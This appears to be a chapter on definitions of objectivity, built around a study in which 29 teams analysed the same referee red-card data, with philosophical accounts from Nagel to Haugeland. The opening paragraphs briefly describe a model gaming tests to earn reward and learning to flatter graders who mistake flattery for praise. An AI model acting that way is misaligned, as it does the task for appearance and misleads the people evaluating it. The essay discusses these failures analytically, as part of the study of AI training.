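What trainers reward or correct, known as the training signal, often limits how well a model learns ethical conduct. If a model earns a reward whenever its program passes a test, it can succeed by writing good programs or by fooling the test. Many more rewards of the same kind won't necessarily favour the honest method. The trainers have to change what they reward, for example by reading the code or using tests the model can't exploit.

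A shortage of evidence seems to explain what happened with the model trained on flawed code. The trainers' examples fit several ways of behaving, just as the five mushrooms fitted eight possible answers. That would also explain why a few hundred good examples helped so much. But it doesn't cover cases in which the graders make systematic mistakes. If they reward flattery because they mistake it for honest praise, more examples will teach the model to flatter them better. A more capable learner would probably discover sooner that flattery is rewarded.

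## One dataset analysed by twenty-nine teams: what defining objectivity requires

A grader who rewards flattery needs a way to judge answers that doesn't depend on how they make her feel. People call such judgement objective, but the word has at least two senses. It can describe an inquiry whose results don't depend on who conducts it, or a mind that represents things as independent of itself. Someone represents a stone this way when she takes it to be there whether or not she is looking at it. A dog can probably do this too, though it can't conduct a study. Most definitions of objectivity concern inquiry, and a study of football referees is a good test of them.

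### Red cards and skin tone

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked them all whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match.

The data covered 2,053 male footballers who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13, and all the referees they had played under in their careers. For each of 146,028 player–referee pairs, the file listed how many matches they had shared and how many red cards the referee had given the player. Two people who didn't know the research question rated the skin tone of 1,586 players from photographs, and their ratings agreed closely.

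Each team designed its own analysis. About five other teams, on average, then commented on its method without having seen its results, and the team could change its approach before submitting a final answer.

The teams' answers were odds ratios: the odds of a red card for players with very dark skin divided by the odds for players with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If players with very light skin got a red card in 4 of every 1,000 matches, players with very dark skin would get one in about 3.6 by the lowest estimate, 5.2 by the median and 11.6 by the highest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between darker skin and more red cards, and the other nine did not.

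The full range exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates were very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the highest ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The other 27 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.71. Still, a team chosen at random would have had a 31 per cent chance of finding no clear link.

### Why the teams disagreed

The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, the other factors an analysis accounts for. Twenty teams controlled for the player's position, and three controlled for nothing except the number of matches. The teams also used different statistical models. The median estimate was 1.21 for teams that used linear models and 1.34 for those that used logistic models.

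Differences in skill explain little of the variation in estimates. Nine teams had clearly more statistical expertise than the rest, but their estimates varied about as much. Teams whose methods other analysts rated highly had a median estimate of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest.

A better explanation is that the question had more than one meaning. Suppose defenders get 6 red cards per 1,000 matches and forwards get 3, whatever their skin tone. If two thirds of dark-skinned players and one third of light-skinned players are defenders, dark-skinned players get 5 cards on average and light-skinned players get 4. A team that ignores position finds that dark-skinned players get 25 per cent more red cards, while a team that controls for position finds no difference. Both are right, but only the second team has begun to find out whether referees treat similar players differently.

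The estimates vary much less when the question is settled first. For the question of whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, 486 combinations of reasonable choices give odds ratios with a median of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the 29 teams. But the dataset did not record how many minutes each man played or how often he committed fouls, so all 486 estimates could be wrong in the same direction. At the end of the project, 78 per cent of the analysts agreed that there was a link but that its cause was unknown.

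### Detachment and freedom from values

It isn't obvious which of the 29 analyses was objective. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes objectivity as detachment from any particular viewpoint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, he thinks we reach this idea in three steps. First, we realise that things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies. Then we realise that they also act on one another and could exist unperceived, so they may differ from how they appear. Finally, we try to conceive of them independently of any viewpoint. For example, the same day may seem hot to someone from Durham and cold to someone from Mexico, but both can accept that it was 21 °C.

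This makes sense of using raters who didn't know the research question. It doesn't help us choose among the 29 estimates, because every team could say its estimate described how things really are. A completely detached description would also leave out the subject of the study. Red cards exist only because people follow the rules of football, and skin tone matters here because of how people see one another. Nagel can answer that detachment comes in degrees. A league's records are more detached than a fan's memories, though neither is a view from nowhere. He also accepts that the most detached view omits some real things.

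Another definition equates objectivity with freedom from values. Its defenders usually allow scientists to choose a topic for moral or political reasons and to prefer simple or accurate theories. But they want scientists to keep moral, political and personal values out of how they gather evidence and accept hypotheses. By this definition, an analyst who removes players from the data until the referees appear unbiased is not objective.

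Much of the disagreement would probably have remained even if every analyst had met this standard. The correlation between team leaders' initial opinions and their final estimates was only 0.14, though with so few teams the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.49. By the time the leaders submitted their final analyses, the correlation between their opinions and estimates had risen to 0.43, which suggests that the results changed some minds. Freedom from values is also not enough for a good analysis, since tossing a coin would answer the question without relying on values. Defenders can reply that they offer it as one requirement among several, but they also need to show that scientists can meet it.

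### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

Suppose a league is deciding whether to retrain its referees. If they aren't biased, retraining them does 1 unit of harm by wasting time and money. If they are biased and the league does nothing, the players suffer 4 units of harm. Let p be the probability that the referees are biased. The expected harm of retraining them is 1 − p, and the expected harm of doing nothing is 4p, so the league should retrain them if p is above 20 per cent.

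Now suppose the league is deciding whether to dismiss them. Dismissing unbiased referees does 4 units of harm, and keeping biased ones does 1. Dismissal is better only if 4(1 − p) is less than p, so p must be above 80 per cent. If p is 50 per cent, the league should retrain the referees but not dismiss them. How strong the evidence must be before the league acts as if the referees are biased depends on what it plans to do.

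In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. An analyst can report a probability of 50 per cent and leave the decision to the league. She also doesn't have to foresee everyone who might use her result.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He said an analyst who reports a probability of 50 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 50 per cent, and she could be wrong about that too. She can reduce the risk by reporting a range, such as 30 to 70 per cent. Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists who express their uncertainty carefully enough can largely avoid making moral or political value judgements when they report results.

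The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks values enter much earlier. In a 2000 paper, she discussed studies of whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in rats. Experts often disagreed about whether a tissue sample was cancerous. Classifying the doubtful samples as cancerous could make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and lead to needless regulation, while classifying them as harmless could leave people exposed to a poison. Researchers have to make this choice before they have any probability to report.

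They could calculate the result twice, once counting every doubtful sample as cancerous and once counting none. This works well when they have only a few choices to make. But each additional choice can widen the range of results, and a regulator can do little with a report that the risk is somewhere between negligible and severe.

Douglas thinks values may help to decide how much evidence is enough but must never count as evidence. For example, the league's wish to avoid a scandal is not evidence that its referees are fair. In practice, these two roles can be hard to tell apart. An analyst who fears making a false accusation might choose a statistical model that rarely finds bias, which could be reasonable caution or a way of getting the answer she wants. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested in 1960 that professional conventions, such as the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance,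 take this choice away from individuals. But someone had to choose the convention, and it may protect against one kind of mistake better than another.

So a mind can track the truth and still care what happens if it is wrong. A person, like the animal that runs from every rustle in the grass, can be very cautious and still judge the risk accurately.

### Fixed procedures and agreement

If all 29 teams had run the same program, they would have got the same number. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call this kind of objectivity mechanical, because it replaces personal judgement with a routine. In 1969, for example, the Nixon administration proposed linking American social security payments to a price index so that increases would no longer depend on political bargaining.

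A routine protects people against favouritism, but someone has to choose it, and everyone who follows a bad one makes the same mistake. For example, a rule to control for every variable in the file would mean controlling for the number of goals a player had scored. A player who has been sent off can't score, so red cards would affect one of the controls. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that making the teams commit to their plans in advance wouldn't have removed the variation, because they would have committed to different plans. Defenders of fixed procedures can say that a published routine is at least easier to check than a private judgement, and that people can correct it once they find a fault.

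Objectivity could also be defined as agreement between inquirers, since we trust a measurement more when other people get the same result. But as we saw with Wason's puzzle, groups can agree on the wrong cards, so agreement is better evidence when people reach it separately.

Such agreement is only moderately common in social science. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), 457 analysts carried out 504 new analyses of the data from 100 published studies. They reached the original researchers' conclusion in 74 per cent of these analyses, found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24 per cent, and found the opposite effect in 2 per cent.

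They agreed much less often about the size of the effects. If the original researchers found that a course raised scores by 0.40 standard deviations, for example, a new estimate counted as the same only if it was between 0.35 and 0.45. About 34 per cent of the new estimates were this close. Analysts who rated their own expertise more highly didn't come closer to the original estimates.

At least five analysts worked on each study. If five analysts each had an independent 74 per cent chance of confirming the original conclusion, all five would confirm it for about 22 per cent of the studies (0.74^5 ≈ 0.22). All the analysts confirmed it for 34 of the 100 studies. This suggests that disagreement is concentrated in some studies, while the conclusions of others hold up under almost any reasonable analysis. The conclusions of experiments held up more often than those of observational studies like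 the one on red cards. However, the analysts could read the original studies, so some of their agreement may not have been independent.

Defining objectivity as agreement also makes it hard to describe a lone dissenter who is right. If 28 teams overlook an error in the data and one team finds it, that team's analysis is the best of the 29 even before anyone else accepts it. A defender of the definition can answer that objectivity is the agreement people would reach if they all had the evidence and considered it properly. That is more plausible, but it requires a definition of "properly".

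### Criticism under Longino's four norms

The philosopher Helen Longino tries to describe proper consideration. She thinks objectivity belongs mainly to communities, and that a community is objective to the extent that criticism can change what its members think. She sets out four norms:

- There must be recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Members must share some standards to which critics can appeal.
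- The community must change in response to criticism over time.
- Qualified members must have equal intellectual authority, so that an argument doesn't win because of who made it.

The football project did fairly well by these norms. The teams reviewed one another's methods, could revise their own, and debated the results by email. Criticism also uncovered a problem in the analyses of ten teams, which had controlled for the player's club or league. The file recorded only where each man was playing when the data were collected, so if a player had moved from Spain to England, it would list an English club even for his matches in Spain. The organisers asked these teams to rerun their analyses without the two variables and let them decide which version to submit.

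The estimates still varied widely after the debate. Longino could reply that she claimed only that criticism makes a community's beliefs less dependent on any one member's assumptions, not that it would produce a single answer. A more serious difficulty is that a community could follow all four norms and still be wrong if every member shares an assumption that nobody thinks to question. That is why she wants critics with different backgrounds and values. But the norm of equal authority applies only to qualified members, and the people who decide who is qualified may share the assumption too.

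### Results that stay the same

In *Invariances* (2001), the philosopher Robert Nozick explains objectivity in terms of what stays the same when something else changes. He draws on special relativity, in which observers moving relative to each other can disagree about how much time and distance separate two events but agree about a certain combination of the two. Suppose one observer finds that two events are 5 years and 3 light-years apart. Another, moving at three fifths of the speed of light relative to the first, finds that they happened in the same place 4 years apart. If each squares the time and subtracts the square of the distance, both get 16 (25 − 9 and 16 − 0). This quantity is objective in Nozick's sense, but the time and the distance separately are not.

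One could treat the 29 analyses as 29 observers. Twenty-seven of the estimates were above 1, so the direction of the link was nearly invariant, but its size varied. This seems a sensible way to draw conclusions from the project without having to choose the best analysis.

Defining objectivity as invariance works only if we know which changes should make no difference. An estimate should stay the same if an analyst measures players' heights in inches instead of centimetres, but it can change if she starts controlling for players' positions, because she is then answering a different question. Physicists can use a theory to work out which changes to consider, but the football analysts had no such theory. Nozick accepts that people have to learn which changes matter as they learn about the world. That is reasonable, but it means an inquiry into a subject nobody understands yet can't start from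 invariance.

### Douglas's eight senses

A single definition is hard to find, perhaps because there isn't one. In 2004 Douglas distinguished eight senses of "objective" and argued that none of them reduces to another. The first two in the table concern how people deal with the world, the next three how an individual thinks, and the last three how people work together. The examples apply these senses to the question about referees.

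| Sense | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulable | People can use the thing reliably to bring about something else | A league retrains its referees, and the gap in red cards closes |
| Convergent | Different methods lead to the same result | Match records and experiments with referees both reveal a gap |
| Detached | Nobody uses a wish as evidence | An analyst reports a gap that she had hoped not to find |
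| Value-free | No values affect the reasoning | An analyst ignores the harm that a mistake could do |
| Value-neutral | The inquirer takes a balanced position on disputed values | A reviewer treats the concerns of players and referees fairly |
| Procedural | Anyone who follows the procedure gets the same result | Two teams run the same program |
| Concordant | People's judgements agree | Two raters give a player the same skin tone |
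| Interactive | People agree after criticising one another | The teams debate whether to control for club and settle the matter |

People can be objective in one of these senses but not another. Two teams that run the same faulty program are objective in the procedural sense, even though a better method would give a different result. An analyst who demands stronger evidence before accusing anyone can be detached, but she isn't value-free. Detachment is the sense closest to what earlier sections called unbiased truth-tracking, and a person can have it while working alone.

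The eight senses of objectivity may share a common core, perhaps that we call something objective when we have good reason to trust it. We would still need to distinguish the eight, because there are different reasons to trust something. If a friend says that a thermometer is trustworthy, it matters whether she means that it agrees with other thermometers or only that nobody has tampered with it.

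### Burge on perception

All eight senses of objectivity presuppose people who can already think about things like players and referees. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that this more basic ability begins with perception.

Suppose a referee watches a player who is 1.8 metres tall run from 10 to 20 metres away. The angle he takes up in her field of view falls from about 0.18 to 0.09 radians, but he doesn't seem to shrink, because her visual system allows for distance, which it estimates from various cues. For small angles, height is roughly angle times distance, and 0.18 × 10 and 0.09 × 20 both equal 1.8. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy, and it also occurs with colour and shape.

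Burge thinks constancies separate perception from mere sensitivity. The caterpillars described earlier climb towards light, but this requires only a response to the light that reaches them. A creature with size constancy represents the object's size, which stays the same while the object's effects on the creature's senses change. Burge thinks some quite simple animals have this ability, including bees and jumping spiders. He rejects the view, common among twentieth-century philosophers, that a creature can't represent an objective world unless it can think about the difference between appearance and reality.

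If Burge is right, representing things as independent of oneself requires much less than conducting an objective inquiry, and a great many animals do it. One objection is that this may require too little, since a camera can correct for the colour of the light and few people think it has a mind. Burge would probably answer that perception belongs to a whole creature, which uses it to eat, find its way and avoid danger, while a camera has no such activities of its own.

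Perceptual constancy is less clearly necessary for every mind. We can imagine a mind with no senses that thinks only about numbers. It could believe that 91 is prime, try dividing by 7 and correct itself. It would then treat numbers as independent of its opinions without perceiving anything. Perhaps nothing could come to think about numbers without first perceiving things. Perception would then be a causal precondition for having a mind, like the chess teacher in the earlier example, rather than part of what a mind is.

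### Davidson on triangulation

In essays from the 1980s and 1990s, Davidson argued that perception isn't enough for having beliefs about an objective world, and that only creatures that communicate can have them.

Davidson starts from the problem of what makes a thought about one thing and not another. A child learns to say "table" when there is a table in front of her. The table causes her to say it, but so do the light it reflects and the pattern this light makes on her retina, so something has to make her word refer to the table and not to the pattern. Davidson's answer, which he calls triangulation, is that another person responds to the same thing. If we draw one line from the child to what she is responding to and another from her teacher, the lines meet at the table, because the pattern on the child's retina is not the one on her teacher's.

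Davidson also argues from error that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that a belief can be false. He thinks people get this idea from cases in which their responses differ. If a child says "table" and the teacher says "no, that's a bench", the child can learn that calling the thing a table doesn't make it one.

Triangulation doesn't always pick out one object. Two fans who watch the same match on television both respond to the players, but they also both respond to the broadcast signal. Davidson could say that the fans' thoughts are about the players because people naturally find players similar to each other, and don't group signals that way. That seems right, but then what their thoughts are about depends partly on a way of grouping things that each of them may have had before they met.

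The argument from error also seems to require too much. A dog that digs where it buried a bone and finds nothing may dig somewhere else. It has changed its mind about where the bone is, without thinking that its earlier belief was false. Davidson would say that this description is useful but that the dog has no real beliefs. He needs an independent reason for this, since he and his opponents disagree about whether a creature that lacks the concept of error can have beliefs. Triangulation is more convincing as an account of how people come to understand objective truth than as a condition for having a mind.

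### Commitment to the world

The American philosopher John Haugeland also thought that representing an objective world takes more than perception, but for him the further requirement was commitment. Suppose a chess player sees what looks like a rook moving diagonally. If she is committed to playing chess, she can't just accept this. She looks again, checks whether the piece is really a bishop, and asks whether someone has knocked the board. If such things kept happening and she couldn't explain them, she would eventually have to admit that this wasn't a game of chess. In *Having Thought* (1998), Haugeland argues that scientists treat measurements that conflict with their theories in the same way. Because they refuse to tolerate apparent impossibilities, they can discover that their theories are wrong.

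Brian Cantwell Smith developed this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes "reckoning", the calculation and classification that computers do very well, from "judgment". A program may label an X-ray correctly, but on Smith's view that is only reckoning unless the program understands that its label is about an actual patient, cares whether the label is right, and holds itself accountable if it isn't. He describes this commitment as ethical. If he is right, truth-tracking and ethics are connected, because making genuine judgements about the world requires a kind of responsibility towards it.

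However, being answerable to the facts is different from being answerable to people. A poisoner may care about getting the dose right, check it twice and blame himself for an error. The paperclip machine would have good reason to be just as careful when measuring steel. Smith could reply that the poisoner's judgement is incomplete because he fails to appreciate something real, the importance of his victim's life. But anyone who doubts that intelligence requires ethics will also doubt that good judgement about poisons requires appreciating the importance of the victim's life.

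It is also unclear whether accuracy requires caring. A ship's navigation program can compare its satellite position with readings from other instruments, detect a conflict, and reject the faulty reading. Haugeland might reply that the commitment belongs to the engineers who decided which conflicts to look for. That is fair for this program, but a system could in principle find new kinds of conflict and give up its own assumptions when nothing else resolved them. If it did everything a committed scientist does, anyone who claimed that it still lacked something would need a further argument.

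People don't always care either. A bored clerk who copies down temperatures all day may not mind whether they are right, yet he believes that it was 12 °C at noon. Haugeland can say that the clerk is capable of commitment but isn't exercising it. His view would then require only that a judge be able to care about the truth, and the poisoner can do that.

Bruiger (2021) gives a different account of caring in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, arguing that things matter to organisms, and not to machines, because an organism's life depends on its environment. This explains why animals have something at stake, but it doesn't explain judgement. The caterpillars' lives depend on finding leaves, but they don't seem to make judgements about where the leaves are. A mathematician, by contrast, can care deeply about whether a proof is correct even if her survival doesn't depend on it.

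### What a definition has to specify

Anyone who defines objectivity has to specify what is supposed to be objective, which could be a perception, a person's reasoning, a procedure, a result or a whole community. In the football project, an honest analyst could use a poor method, and a careful community could reach a false conclusion. They also have to specify what it is objective about, since an analysis can be objective about how many red cards players received but not about why they received them.

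A definition of objectivity also has to specify whose influence it excludes. The number of red cards should not depend on which analyst counts them, but it does depend on the referees, whose influence the analysts wanted to study. Bruiger correctly remarks that information reduces someone's uncertainty and that people measure intelligence for their own purposes, but this doesn't make the measurements arbitrary. A tailor measures a customer's arm to make a sleeve, and another tailor should still get the same length.

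There also has to be a way to check whether the standard has been met. To test perceptual constancy, an experimenter can move an object further away and see whether an animal still treats it as the same size. To test a procedure, two people can follow it separately and compare their results.

The check must not assume what it is meant to establish. If an objective analysis is one that an unbiased analyst would produce, and an unbiased analyst is one who produces objective analyses, the definitions don't help anyone recognise either. Early thermometer makers had a similar problem. Mercury, water and air expand differently between the freezing and boiling points of water, so thermometers made with them gave different readings. Finding out which was right seemed to require a thermometer already known to be accurate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, scientists eventually compared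 thermometers of the same type with one another and preferred air thermometers, because these agreed best. Their agreement didn't prove that they gave the true temperature, but a type whose own readings conflicted couldn't be reliable.

A less circular test of the football analyses would use data with a known right answer. Researchers could simulate a season of matches in which referees were exactly 20 per cent more likely to send off dark-skinned players for the same foul, give the teams the records without the figure, and see whose methods recovered it. The test would be a good guide to the real data only if the simulated players, fouls and referees were enough like real ones.
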